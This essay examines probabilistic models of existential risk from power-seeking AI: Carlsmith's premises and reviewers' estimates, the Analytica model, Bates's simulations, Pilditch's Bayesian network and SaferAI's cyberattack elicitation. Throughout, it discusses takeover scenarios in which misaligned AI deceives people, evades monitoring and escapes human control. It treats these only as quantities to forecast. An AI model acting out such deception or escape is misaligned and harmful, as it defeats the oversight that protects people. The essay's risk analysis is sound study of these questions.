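| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
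| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | – | 2 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | – | <0.001 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | – | >77 |

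Among the nine reviewers who gave answers for every premise, the highest product is about two million times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from Thorstad's answers on the third and fifth premises. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that they could disempower people permanently.

A model that only multiplies Kokotajlo's six answers would give 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He worried that multiplying a long series of stages produces numbers that are too low, an objection the next section discusses.

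The premises are more useful for showing where Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree. Aschenbrenner's risk estimate is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they agree on premises 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to take longer to arrive, which cuts the risk by a factor of 2.6. He also halved the chance that power-seeking would grow into permanent disempowerment. He nearly halved the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because AI systems might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

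On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner argued that competition already keeps powerful agents with the wrong goals, such as China and Amazon, in check. He added that a misaligned system would emerge among many other AI systems, some of them built to stop hackers, and that governments could cut off its supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres. He therefore thought that a takeover would need either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

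Carlsmith replied that humans also compete with each other, and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future. AI systems could likewise hold each other in check while people fell behind all of them. The systems wouldn't have to conspire to fail together, because if nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

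Carlsmith concluded that much of their disagreement was about whether people, with the tools they can control, would stay competitive with misaligned AI. No premise states this crux. It is one of several considerations behind the 40% probability he gives the fifth premise, so readers who see only the numbers can't tell that he considered it.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Their median estimates in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

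### The Analytica version

Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, built Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, the software the MTAIR team had used for its map. They hoped a shared model would help people who disagree about AI talk to each other. Their precedent was a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options. But those organisations were discussing platforms that already existed, whereas people who disagree about AI also disagree about what kind of system will exist.

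The model has about 150 objects and runs in a web browser. Users set six probabilities with sliders, and the model multiplies them, displaying the running product after each stage. The year 2070 does not enter the calculation, so users can choose another date and adjust the probabilities to suit it. The 0.37% result in the post's screenshot comes from sample slider settings and is not anyone's estimate of the risk.

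Users can also load the reviewers' answers. Some reviewers then come out as "null", which Martin and colleagues put down to reluctance to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. The gaps in the reviewers' table suggest how this happened:

- Soares replaced the last five premises with two of his own, giving 95% to each. With his 85% for the first premise, that makes about 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praised the report but called 5% much too low.
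- The anonymous computer scientist, who had doubts about the definition of APS systems, gave no probability for the third premise.
- Wallace gave none for the sixth. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, so a sixth could only have lowered the result.

Software can't multiply a missing number, so the model has no result for the most pessimistic reviewer.

Martin and colleagues report a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but the nine complete products in the table have a median of 3.5%. The model probably takes the median answer to each premise first and then multiplies. In the table, those medians are 70%, 80%, 57.5%, 65%, 50% and 85%, which multiply to 8.9%. A slightly different set of reviewers could explain the remaining difference.

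The two methods disagree because the sceptics doubt different premises. Garfinkel gives a low probability to the third, the software engineer to the fourth, and Aschenbrenner to the first and fifth. For each premise, most reviewers aren't especially sceptical, so the median stays fairly high. The 9.15% therefore seems to describe an imaginary reviewer who gives the median answer for every premise, and most of the actual reviewers had lower overall estimates.

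The post also has two charts of the spread of opinion, which give different summaries:

- With the settings "Median of all reviewers" and "Reviewer's spread", about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%, and about 5% put it above 27%.
- With a selection of experts that the post does not name, half put the risk below 1%, and 10% put it above 15%.

The "experts" in these charts are simulated. The model fits a curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise, then draws from the six curves independently, so a simulated expert who is pessimistic about one premise is no more likely than any other to be pessimistic about the next. (The next section covers how this affects the result.) But Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the nine reviewers with complete answers, gave high answers on almost every premise. As a result, 22% of that group have estimates above 17%, about twice the share in the first chart.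 Nine people are weak evidence about experts in general, but neither chart is a count of real opinions.

### From the weights to a final figure

Carlsmith's argument takes the inside view. Martin and colleagues wanted to include the outside view as well, and considered five classes of similar cases:

- **New species.** Humans displaced other animals largely because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans.
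- **Predictions of catastrophe.** Many have been wrong, perhaps because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once someone warns them.
- **The most important century.** Permanent changes to civilisation are so rare that one is unlikely in any given century. Against this, economic growth has been so fast lately that some dramatic change may be due.
- **Long-range forecasts.** People who predict the distant future rarely find out whether their methods work.
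- **Transformative technologies.** Forecasters often overestimate how much a new technology will change.

The model reduces these considerations to two inputs. For each, the user enters a number from 0 (the arguments imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). Some considerations also have their own boxes in the diagram, with dashed arrows to show that they should inform the user's judgment but do not enter the calculation.

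The user then sets three groups of weights. The post describes what the weights do but doesn't give the formula, so this example assumes ordinary weighted averages. The user's own estimate, the outside-view numbers and the weights are invented.

1. **Combine the inside-view estimates.** The user's own six probabilities multiply to 2%. They give this result a weight of 3, and give Nanda's 9% and Lifland's 30% a weight of 1 each: (3 × 2 + 9 + 30) / 5 = 9%.
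2. **Combine the outside-view estimates.** One input is 2%, with a weight of 1. The other is 0.5%, with a weight of 2: (2 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 1%.
3. **Combine the two views.** The weight on the outside view is always 1. If the user gives Carlsmith's argument a weight of 3, the final figure is (3 × 9 + 1) / 4 = 7%.

If the user trusted both views equally, the last step would give 5%. Lifland's estimate has only a fifth of the inside-view weight but contributes 6 of the 9 percentage points in the first step, because an average of very unequal numbers depends mostly on the largest.

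Averaging is also an odd way to use most of these outside-view arguments. If detailed predictions of catastrophe usually fail, that is a reason to trust Carlsmith's argument less, but it is hardly a separate estimate of the risk from AI. With the weights above, entering zero for both outside-view inputs still gives 6.75%, so even the most extreme outside-view scepticism removes only a quarter of the inside-view risk. To reduce it further, a sceptic would have to lower the weight on Carlsmith's argument.

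Users of the model can also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's outside-view worries were that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discussed AI with were already concerned about it. He tried, roughly, to allow for both in his six probabilities. A user who starts from those probabilities and then averages in a low outside-view estimate lowers the result again for the same reasons.

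Martin and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to merge inside and outside views in any deep way, and offered the weights as a first attempt that others might improve.

### The workshop on the model

In a comment under the post, the organiser of a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme, reported the group's feedback after working through the model. The participants recommended giving the outside view more weight than the default setting did, and suggested equal weights. Most of their other criticisms were of the premises.

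Several participants wanted to split the third premise because it combines whether anyone will build misaligned APS systems with how hard aligned ones are to build. If alignment takes little extra effort but one careless company neglects it, the premise is false because aligned systems are no harder to build, yet a misaligned system exists. The participants also thought the premise was unclear about whether developers would detect misalignment, which matters because developers who discover that a system is misaligned are less likely to deploy it.

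The fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage fitted poorly with some of the takeovers the group imagined. In one, people gradually hand power to a system that seems aligned, and it gains its resources legally. In another, an AI quietly takes control through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither has to cause much measurable damage before it succeeds, so a forecaster who applies the threshold literally would exclude both. The group was also unsure whether spending on defence against AI should count towards the trillion.

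The reviewers' answers suggest a related problem with the line between the fourth and fifth premises. The software engineer gave them 10% and 90%, and Aschenbrenner gave them 65% and 20%. These pairs differ widely but have similar products, 9% and 13%. Both reviewers expected people to respond effectively to misaligned AI, the engineer before the damage reached a trillion dollars and Aschenbrenner afterwards.

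The participants found the term "advanced capability" too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. They also warned against estimating the first premise from forecasts of artificial general intelligence, because an AI could match people at a wide range of tasks without the abilities it would need to take over. The superforecasters put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80% and the chance of artificial general intelligence by then at 40%. These estimates can both be right because the definitions differ, but using the 40% figure for the first premise would halve the final risk.

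The participants also noted that the model covers only systems that seek power. Rapid technological or social change could cause an existential catastrophe without any such system, as in the outcome labeled "extreme Moloch" in the MTAIR map. Carlsmith deliberately excluded these scenarios, so his 5% estimate covers only one kind of AI risk.

The hardest problem was that the third premise can be true in a world that also contains aligned APS systems. Careful developers might have aligned their systems even if reckless ones did not, and those aligned systems might help defend everyone else. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith had argued about a similar point. Anyone estimating the fourth premise has to estimate the chance of serious damage in worlds with and without such defenders and average the results, then use a different average for the fifth premise.

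Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligned defenders exist in half of the worlds where the first three premises are true. Where they exist, the fourth premise has a probability of 50% and the fifth 20%. Where they don't, the probabilities are 80% and 60%. The simple averages are 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's own figures, and they multiply to 26%. But the chance that both premises are true is

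0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.29

or 29%. Defenders make serious damage less likely, so once it has happened, the chance that there are no defenders rises from 50% to 62%. The right answer to the fifth premise is therefore about 45%, not 40%, and with Carlsmith's other numbers the total risk becomes 5.7% instead of 5.1%.

The correction is small here, but it would be larger if defenders made more of a difference. A forecaster can make the correction without changing the model by considering worlds both with and without aligned defenders when estimating the fifth premise. Adding a node for aligned defenders would make this reasoning explicit, but each forecaster would have to supply five probabilities instead of the two now needed for the fourth and fifth premises.

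## How sensitive the result is to the node values

When a risk estimate is a product of probabilities, as in Carlsmith's argument, halving any one of them halves the result. Raising one to 100% has a larger effect the lower it started. Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95%, so making it certain would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. He gave the third premise 40%, so making it certain would raise the total to 12.8%.

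All the premises therefore count equally in the multiplication, and a premise matters more if people disagree about it more. The table measures this by moving one premise at a time from the lowest to the highest answer among the nine reviewers who answered every question, while keeping the other five premises at Carlsmith's values. The last column drops the highest and lowest answer to each premise so that one unusual reviewer can't decide the ranking.

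| Premise | Reviewers' answers | Total risk | Highest ÷ lowest | Without the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 0.1–80% | 0.01–10% | 800 | 5.0 |
| 5. Power-seeking disempowers humanity | 0.5–95% | 0.06–12% | 190 | 4.5 |
| 4. Deployed systems do serious damage | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% | 9 | 3.0 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build APS systems | 20–90% | 1.3–5.8% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
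| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 25–90% | 2.0–7.1% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Thorstad's answers account for the very large ratios on premises 3 and 5. Without the extreme answers, those two premises still rank highest, but only narrowly. The ranking also depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked. Including the anonymous computer scientist's answer of less than 0.1% would move premise 6 from the bottom of the full-range ranking to the top.

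### Random combinations of answers

People are usually unsure about several premises at once. Bates varied them all together in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay entered in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online AI risk forums, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence, so the calculation had no premise about timing.

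Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers together. A single forecast could combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment. About half of the forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave a headline estimate of 1.6%.

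The forecasts cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

But the 1.6% also depends on which average Bates used. The same survey gives three very different figures:

- **18.7%** from averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages.
- **9.65%** from the ordinary mean of the simulated forecasts.
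- **1.6%** from the geometric mean of their odds.

The geometric mean of odds for n probabilities is the nth root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. Very low forecasts affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. For forecasts of 50% and one in a million, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%.

Bates had also used geometric means to average the answers to each question. With ordinary means, the product is 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulated forecasts. The estimate therefore fell because the averages changed, not because of the simulation. Changing the average for each question lowered it from 18.7% to under 10%, and changing the average of the forecasts lowered it to 1.6%. A few low answers also had a large effect. When Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, the 1.6% rose to about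 7%.

### Why the median falls and the mean doesn't

Martin and colleagues reproduced the effect in their Analytica model. They replaced each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a range of possible values and gradually widened the ranges. They called this meta-uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which probability to assign. As it increased, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. (It fell slightly because they held the median of each premise fixed, not its mean.)

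The median is the wrong summary of the risk, because knowing less about AI can lower the median without making the world safer. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two independent premises to be true, and each premise has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. There are then four equally likely combinations.

| First premise | Second premise | Probability of catastrophe |
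|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The median is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25. If both probabilities were known to be 0.5, the risk would also be 0.25, so the uncertainty lowers the median without changing the mean.

If an insurer sold 400 policies against separate events of this kind, 100 for each row of the table, and each policy paid $100 per claim, it should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 claims and a payout of $10,000. If it used the median and charged $9 a policy, it would collect only $3,600. Anyone weighing the cost of a precaution against the chance of a catastrophe needs the mean for the same reason.

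The full distribution matters if people can find out more before they act. Bates gave the example of a house that has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who finds out who did the wiring can replace it or stop worrying, but neither would be a sensible response to the average risk. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, particularly by studying whether people could contain a misaligned system.

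That advice is reasonable, but the survey can't show how much such research would reveal. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on chance events that nobody can predict, and the other because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and that a few years of research would settle which. Research would help the second person much more, but the survey records the same number for both. The spread of the simulated forecasts measures how much respondents disagree, not the chance that we live in a low-risk world.

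### Why the Drake equation is different

Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, even though plausible estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies several uncertain factors to get the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

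In that case, uncertainty changes the answer. If the expected number of civilisations is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, its average is about 25. But a quarter of the time both factors are 0.1 and the expected number is 0.01, so finding nobody isn't very surprising.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated how likely it is that the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy is below one. The answer depends on the low end of the distribution, and more uncertainty puts more of the distribution there. Carlsmith's argument produces a probability of catastrophe. If someone is unsure which probability is right, their overall chance of catastrophe is the mean of the possible probabilities, so the low end has no special importance.

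### When survival needs several successes

The effect on the median reverses in a model where people survive only if several things go right. For example, researchers might have to find a way to align advanced AI, and every developer might then have to use it. If each of these two successes has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, as before, the chance of survival has a median of 9% and a mean of 25%, so the median risk is 91% and the mean risk is 75%. With both probabilities fixed at 0.5, the risk would also be 75%, so uncertainty makes the risk seem higher when it is measured by the median but not by the mean.

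Rewording the premises isn't enough to produce this effect, although Martin and colleagues called it a framing effect. If Carlsmith's six premises were all written as negatives, such as "it will not be possible to build APS systems by 2070", the truth of any one of them would prevent the catastrophe, and the calculation would give the same distribution as before. The effect reverses only if the new model makes a different claim about the world, namely that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

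Soares thinks that claim is close to the truth. Many groups are trying to build advanced AI, and he thinks any one of them could cause an existential catastrophe. To prevent this, someone would have to build an aligned system and then quickly use it to end the danger from all the others.

### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to how people assign probabilities to long chains of premises, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities close to 100% because they seem overconfident, and this greatly lowers the product of a long chain. Six probabilities of 90% multiply to 53%, but six of 60% multiply to less than 5%.

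People may also forget to take the earlier premises as given. A sceptic who thinks that nobody will deploy a dangerous AI system has to imagine a world in which somebody has, and then judge how well people in that world would respond. Those people would probably be less competent than the sceptic had assumed. A chain also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps.

Some evidence suggests that multiplying probabilities along a chain produces low estimates. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was higher than the product of his six answers, and the superforecasters' median overall estimate was higher than the product of their median answers. Neither comparison shows that the higher estimate is correct, and a product of medians may not match any forecaster's view.

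Other results suggest a smaller problem. Bates's respondents gave overall estimates that roughly matched the products of their answers. When Bates merged some of the steps, very low forecasts became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came close to his original result, although he knew that result when he chose the new probabilities.

The objection also applies to a long list of conditions for survival. Someone who gives a 60% chance to each of six necessary successes calculates a 95% risk of catastrophe. But people might succeed in ways that aren't on the list, for example through a series of improvised responses. Martin and colleagues pointed out that humanity had never dealt with earlier threats by following a clear path to complete safety. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, avoided nuclear war without one.

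A forecaster who gives every step a probability of 60% can get a risk of 5% or 95%, depending on whether all six steps are needed for catastrophe or for survival. Giving the two models equal weight produces a risk of 50%. In this example, the choice of model changes the result more than most of the disagreements about single premises in the table of reviewers' answers.

Martin and colleagues thought that forecasters should be uncertain about which kind of model to use, because the choice depends on how they expect a catastrophe to happen. A list of necessary successes makes sense if developers are likely to carry on towards disaster unless someone stops them. Such a list is too demanding if people could respond to the danger in many ways. The team suggested building both kinds of model and comparing them in detail, but had built only the one based on Carlsmith. Participants in the workshop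 on that model thought it was biased towards optimism, but did not think that replacing it with one biased towards pessimism would solve the problem.

### When estimates rise and fall together

The mean stays fixed as uncertainty grows only if the estimates are independent. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. In the earlier example the covariance was zero, which left a mean of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two premises are instead always both 0.1 or both 0.9, the product is 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. If one is high whenever the other is low, the product is always 0.09.

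Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for some dependence between premises. But a reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise may be pessimistic about the others too, perhaps because they expect AI to be extremely capable. Combining answers from different reviewers at random removes this correlation.

In both groups, breaking the link roughly halves the mean:

| Group | Mean of each person's own product | Mean after mixing answers |
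|---|---|---|
| Nine reviewers with complete answers | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Bates's survey | 17.3% | 9.65% |

Bates acknowledged that the method handles correlated answers badly, but thought that an error of about 50% did not invalidate an analysis of risks spread over several orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the overall picture, but it is less convincing for a funder comparing the result with a threshold. The Future Fund, for example, had said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its plans considerably.

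Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If pessimistic reviewers are right about how capable AI will be, they are probably right about several premises, and mixing their answers with other people's loses that information. If they are pessimistic by temperament, the correlation provides little evidence about AI, so there is less reason to keep it.

Safeguards that tend to fail together give less protection than independent ones, as with the two developers who shared a training method. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and doom. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to each other, someone with no reason to favour one probability over another should put the chance of doom higher than it first seems.

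### Pilditch's network

Pilditch, another entrant in the Future Fund's competition, built these dependencies into a Bayesian network with 11 nodes. Pilditch is an expert on modelling complex inferences, not on AI, and borrowed the network's structure from criminal trials. For a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, it has to exist and have a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (a way around human control). The network also includes people's incentive to build and deploy the AI.

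Five nodes have no parents. Their central values for 2070 are:

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| A viable AGI design exists | 65% |
| Developers can't recognise the AI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Developers don't understand the system they put the AI into | 40% |
| That system gives the AI enough power to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

The other six nodes depend on these. Given a viable design, for instance, the AI has an 80% chance of having misaligned goals if developers don't understand the system they put it into, and a 60% chance if they do. The chances that it can get around human control are the same. The probability that there is an incentive to build the AI is 80% if nobody can recognise the danger, but falls to 1% if developers can see that it has the wrong goals and they can't control it.

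Pilditch assumed that the five starting probabilities would rise over time, and gave each a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in 2070. For each year, the simulation drew 10,000 sets of values and ran the network with each set. The central risk estimate was 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Assuming someone has built an AGI, the estimates were 5.3% and 11.2%.

Pilditch noted that the 1.7% was very close to Bates's 1.6%. But Bates assumed that AGI would arrive, set no deadline and used a geometric mean. Pilditch's 11.2% for 2100 and Bates's arithmetic mean of 9.65% are more comparable because both assume AGI, though they cover different periods.

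The central values alone give nearly the same answer for 2070 as the simulation:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 ≈ 0.016

The first three numbers are the probabilities that an AGI is feasible, that a viable design exists, and that the AI would have enough power. The 0.472 is the probability that the AI both has misaligned goals and can get around human control. The 0.395 is the probability that someone then builds it and a catastrophe follows.

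The most important dependency is the shared need for a viable design. Without one, the AI can't exist or have the motive, means or opportunity. Multiplying the overall probabilities of these four conditions as if they were independent, and allowing separately for incentives, counts the chance that no design exists four times. This gives a risk of 0.5%, a third of the correct result.

The other large effect comes from whether developers can recognise the danger. The risk would be 0.2% if they always could and 2.9% if they never could. Their understanding of the system they put the AI into matters much less, since perfect understanding would lower the risk only to 1.2%.

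In this network, unlike in a simple product, the effect of halving a probability depends on which one is halved. Halving the chance that the AI would have enough power halves the total, to 0.8%. Halving the chance that developers can't recognise the danger lowers it to 0.9%, and halving the chance that they don't understand the system lowers it only to 1.4%.

The AI's access to power is also the starting node with the most uncertainty relative to its size. Varying it by one standard deviation in either direction gives a range of about 6% to 34%, which puts the total between 0.5% and 2.7%. Pilditch strongly recommended more research on this node because systems could become more connected and easier to exploit, or countries could separate them after early accidents.

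Many of the other numbers are placeholders, including the 1% value for developers' incentive to build an AI they know to be misaligned and uncontrollable. Competition might lead some of them to build it anyway. Raising that value to 30% would increase the total risk from 1.6% to 2.1%.

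## Where the probabilities come from

Pilditch's network has only 11 nodes, but many of its numbers are still placeholders. Larger networks are harder to fill in because their probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so each extra parent doubles the size of the table. At two minutes per number, an expert would need 16 minutes to fill in the table for a node with three parents (8 numbers) and about 34 hours for a node with ten (1,024 numbers).

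The expert would spend most of those 34 hours on situations they had never considered. Many researchers have a view on how likely a catastrophe is if a company deploys a misaligned system, but few have a separate view on the case where regulators are strict, competitors are a year behind, the system is deceptive and the last warning was a false alarm.

### Shortcuts for large tables

A noisy-OR gate suits a node with several possible causes, each of which could produce the effect alone. For each cause, the modeller asks how likely it is to produce the effect by itself. One more number, the leak, is the probability that the effect happens without any of the listed causes. If the causes work independently, the effect is absent only when every cause that is present fails to produce it:

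P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ belong to the causes that are present. Suppose an AI system could leak dangerous information because of a software flaw (0.3), an outside attack (0.2) or a careless employee (0.1), with a leak term of 0.01. If all three causes are present, the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50%. Four numbers are enough for all eight rows of the table, and ten causes would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

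A noisy-OR gate can't represent one cause strengthening or weakening another. In the invented network with a misaligned system and a warning, the absence of a warning is harmless by itself but raises a misaligned system's risk of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 30%. Since a missing warning never causes a catastrophe alone, the gate would set its probability of causing one to zero, and the risk from a misaligned system would be 10% with or without a warning.

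Other shortcuts make different assumptions.

| Method | Numbers for ten parents | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 | None |
| Noisy-OR with a leak | 11 | Each cause can act alone, and no cause changes the effect of another |
| Log-odds model | 11 | Each parent multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the values of the others |
| Two intermediate nodes with five parents each | 68 | The parents affect the outcome only through their own intermediate node |

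The log-odds model works like the MTAIR team's classifier, in which each fact about evolution or machine learning multiplied the odds by a fixed ratio. Intermediate nodes allow interactions within a group of parents but limit those between groups. These shortcuts are safest when the parents act separately, but many arguments about AI risk depend on combinations of factors. For example, deception is dangerous largely because it defeats monitoring, so a modeller who uses a shortcut for those two nodes may leave out the interaction that was the reason for including them.

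### Experts who reject the question

The remaining probabilities have to be estimated. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgment because many of the risks have no precedent, and predicts that evaluations and experiments will later replace some of that judgment.

Modelers usually show experts a graph, correct it using their comments, ask for a probability distribution for each uncertain node, and perhaps average the answers. The MTAIR team thought this would work only where experts already agreed on the structure. Asking an expert when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is useless if the expert thinks the concept is confused. Two experts who accept the term but understand it differently will give answers that can't sensibly be averaged.

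The team therefore planned to start with the concepts. It adapted a method from anthropology called pile sorting, in which an expert receives cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful. The expert can copy a card into several groups or write new cards, while an interviewer asks why certain terms belong together and whether other people would agree. Comparing the piles should show where experts think about the subject differently. When the team described the method in 2021, it had tested it only internally and had found no clear way to summarise the results except through long discussions.

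The team planned to ask experts for numbers later, along with their confidence in them. It also expected some answers to change the graph. For example, an expert asked how fast computer hardware will improve might say that it depends on whether early AI speeds up economic growth. The modeller would then have a forecast for each case, as well as an arrow that may have been missing from the graph.

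Choosing the experts was also difficult. Questions about evolution might need biologists, while questions about training methods might need machine learning researchers. Generalist forecasters might be better than either group at turning arguments into probabilities. The team most wanted the views of leading researchers, but they had the least time. For some questions, the only people who understood the terms were already worried about AI risk. The team gave the example of whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. Answering that requires knowing what a mesa-optimiser is, and even specialists disagreed about the definition.

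People who reject a question can distort the average by dropping out. Suppose six of ten experts accept a model's concepts and put the final risk at 40%, while the other four reject the concepts and would have put it at 5% if asked in their own terms. The model's average is 40%, but the average of all ten is 26%. Software left out a pessimist in the same way when it returned no result for Nate Soares's answers to Carlsmith.

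The MTAIR team wanted to include rival structures in the model and treat the choice between them as one more uncertainty. This is reasonable with two or three clear alternatives, but much harder when each critic has a different objection, because somebody has to build a graph for each objection and decide how much weight it deserves. The Forecasting Research Institute later avoided a fixed structure by interviewing experts about the events that would change their minds.

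### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, has tried a full elicitation on a narrower subject. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes its nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, such as ransomware against small businesses. The basic equation is

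annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI split the probability that an attack succeeds into probabilities for its stages, such as getting into a network and moving between machines. It took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. It divided a stage further only if this made estimation easier, which was usually not the case for government hackers, whose exact techniques are often unknown.

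The team first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, mostly from data collected before 2024. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the values would change with AI. Typically, it asked how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given stage of an attack on a given target, using a language model that can solve security puzzles up to a certain difficulty. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the true value lay within it. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the experts' disagreements, and the experts answered again.

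One scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The team tested whether language models could do the same job more cheaply. The language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative. The risk model multiplies these quantities directly, so halving both the number of attackers and the damage per attack would cut the total to a quarter, even with perfect probabilities.

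### Narrow questions or one broad one

When SaferAI presented this work in 2026, a critic doubted that all the narrow questions were useful. He thought experts would give better estimates if they were given a description of the AI system and simply asked for the likely annual damage. He was particularly sceptical of the benchmarks, which he thought would reveal little about the impact of a system such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

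Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The critic considered agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers hide that disagreement by choosing the equation themselves.

Kryś thought experts might disagree about the total because they were picturing different events. One might imagine an attack on a dentist's office, and another an attack on a regional supplier. A narrow question gets them to estimate the same thing, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about the equation. Kryś accepted that much could go wrong when the model combined the estimates, and agreed that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the approach.

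The critic's main example was that attackers respond to profits and defenders to losses. SaferAI's models leave out both responses because they treat the quantities as independent. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the number of attacks is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000.

| Relationship | Average successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The two are independent | 40 |
| Easy success attracts more attackers | 50 |
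| Defenders drive attackers away when success rates are high | 30 |

SaferAI's model leaves out the relationship between the success rate and the number of attacks, so its total could be wrong even if experts estimated both perfectly. SaferAI could add the relationship, but it would then have to ask experts about that too. Kryś was unsure whether the improvement would be worth it if experts estimated the relationship badly.

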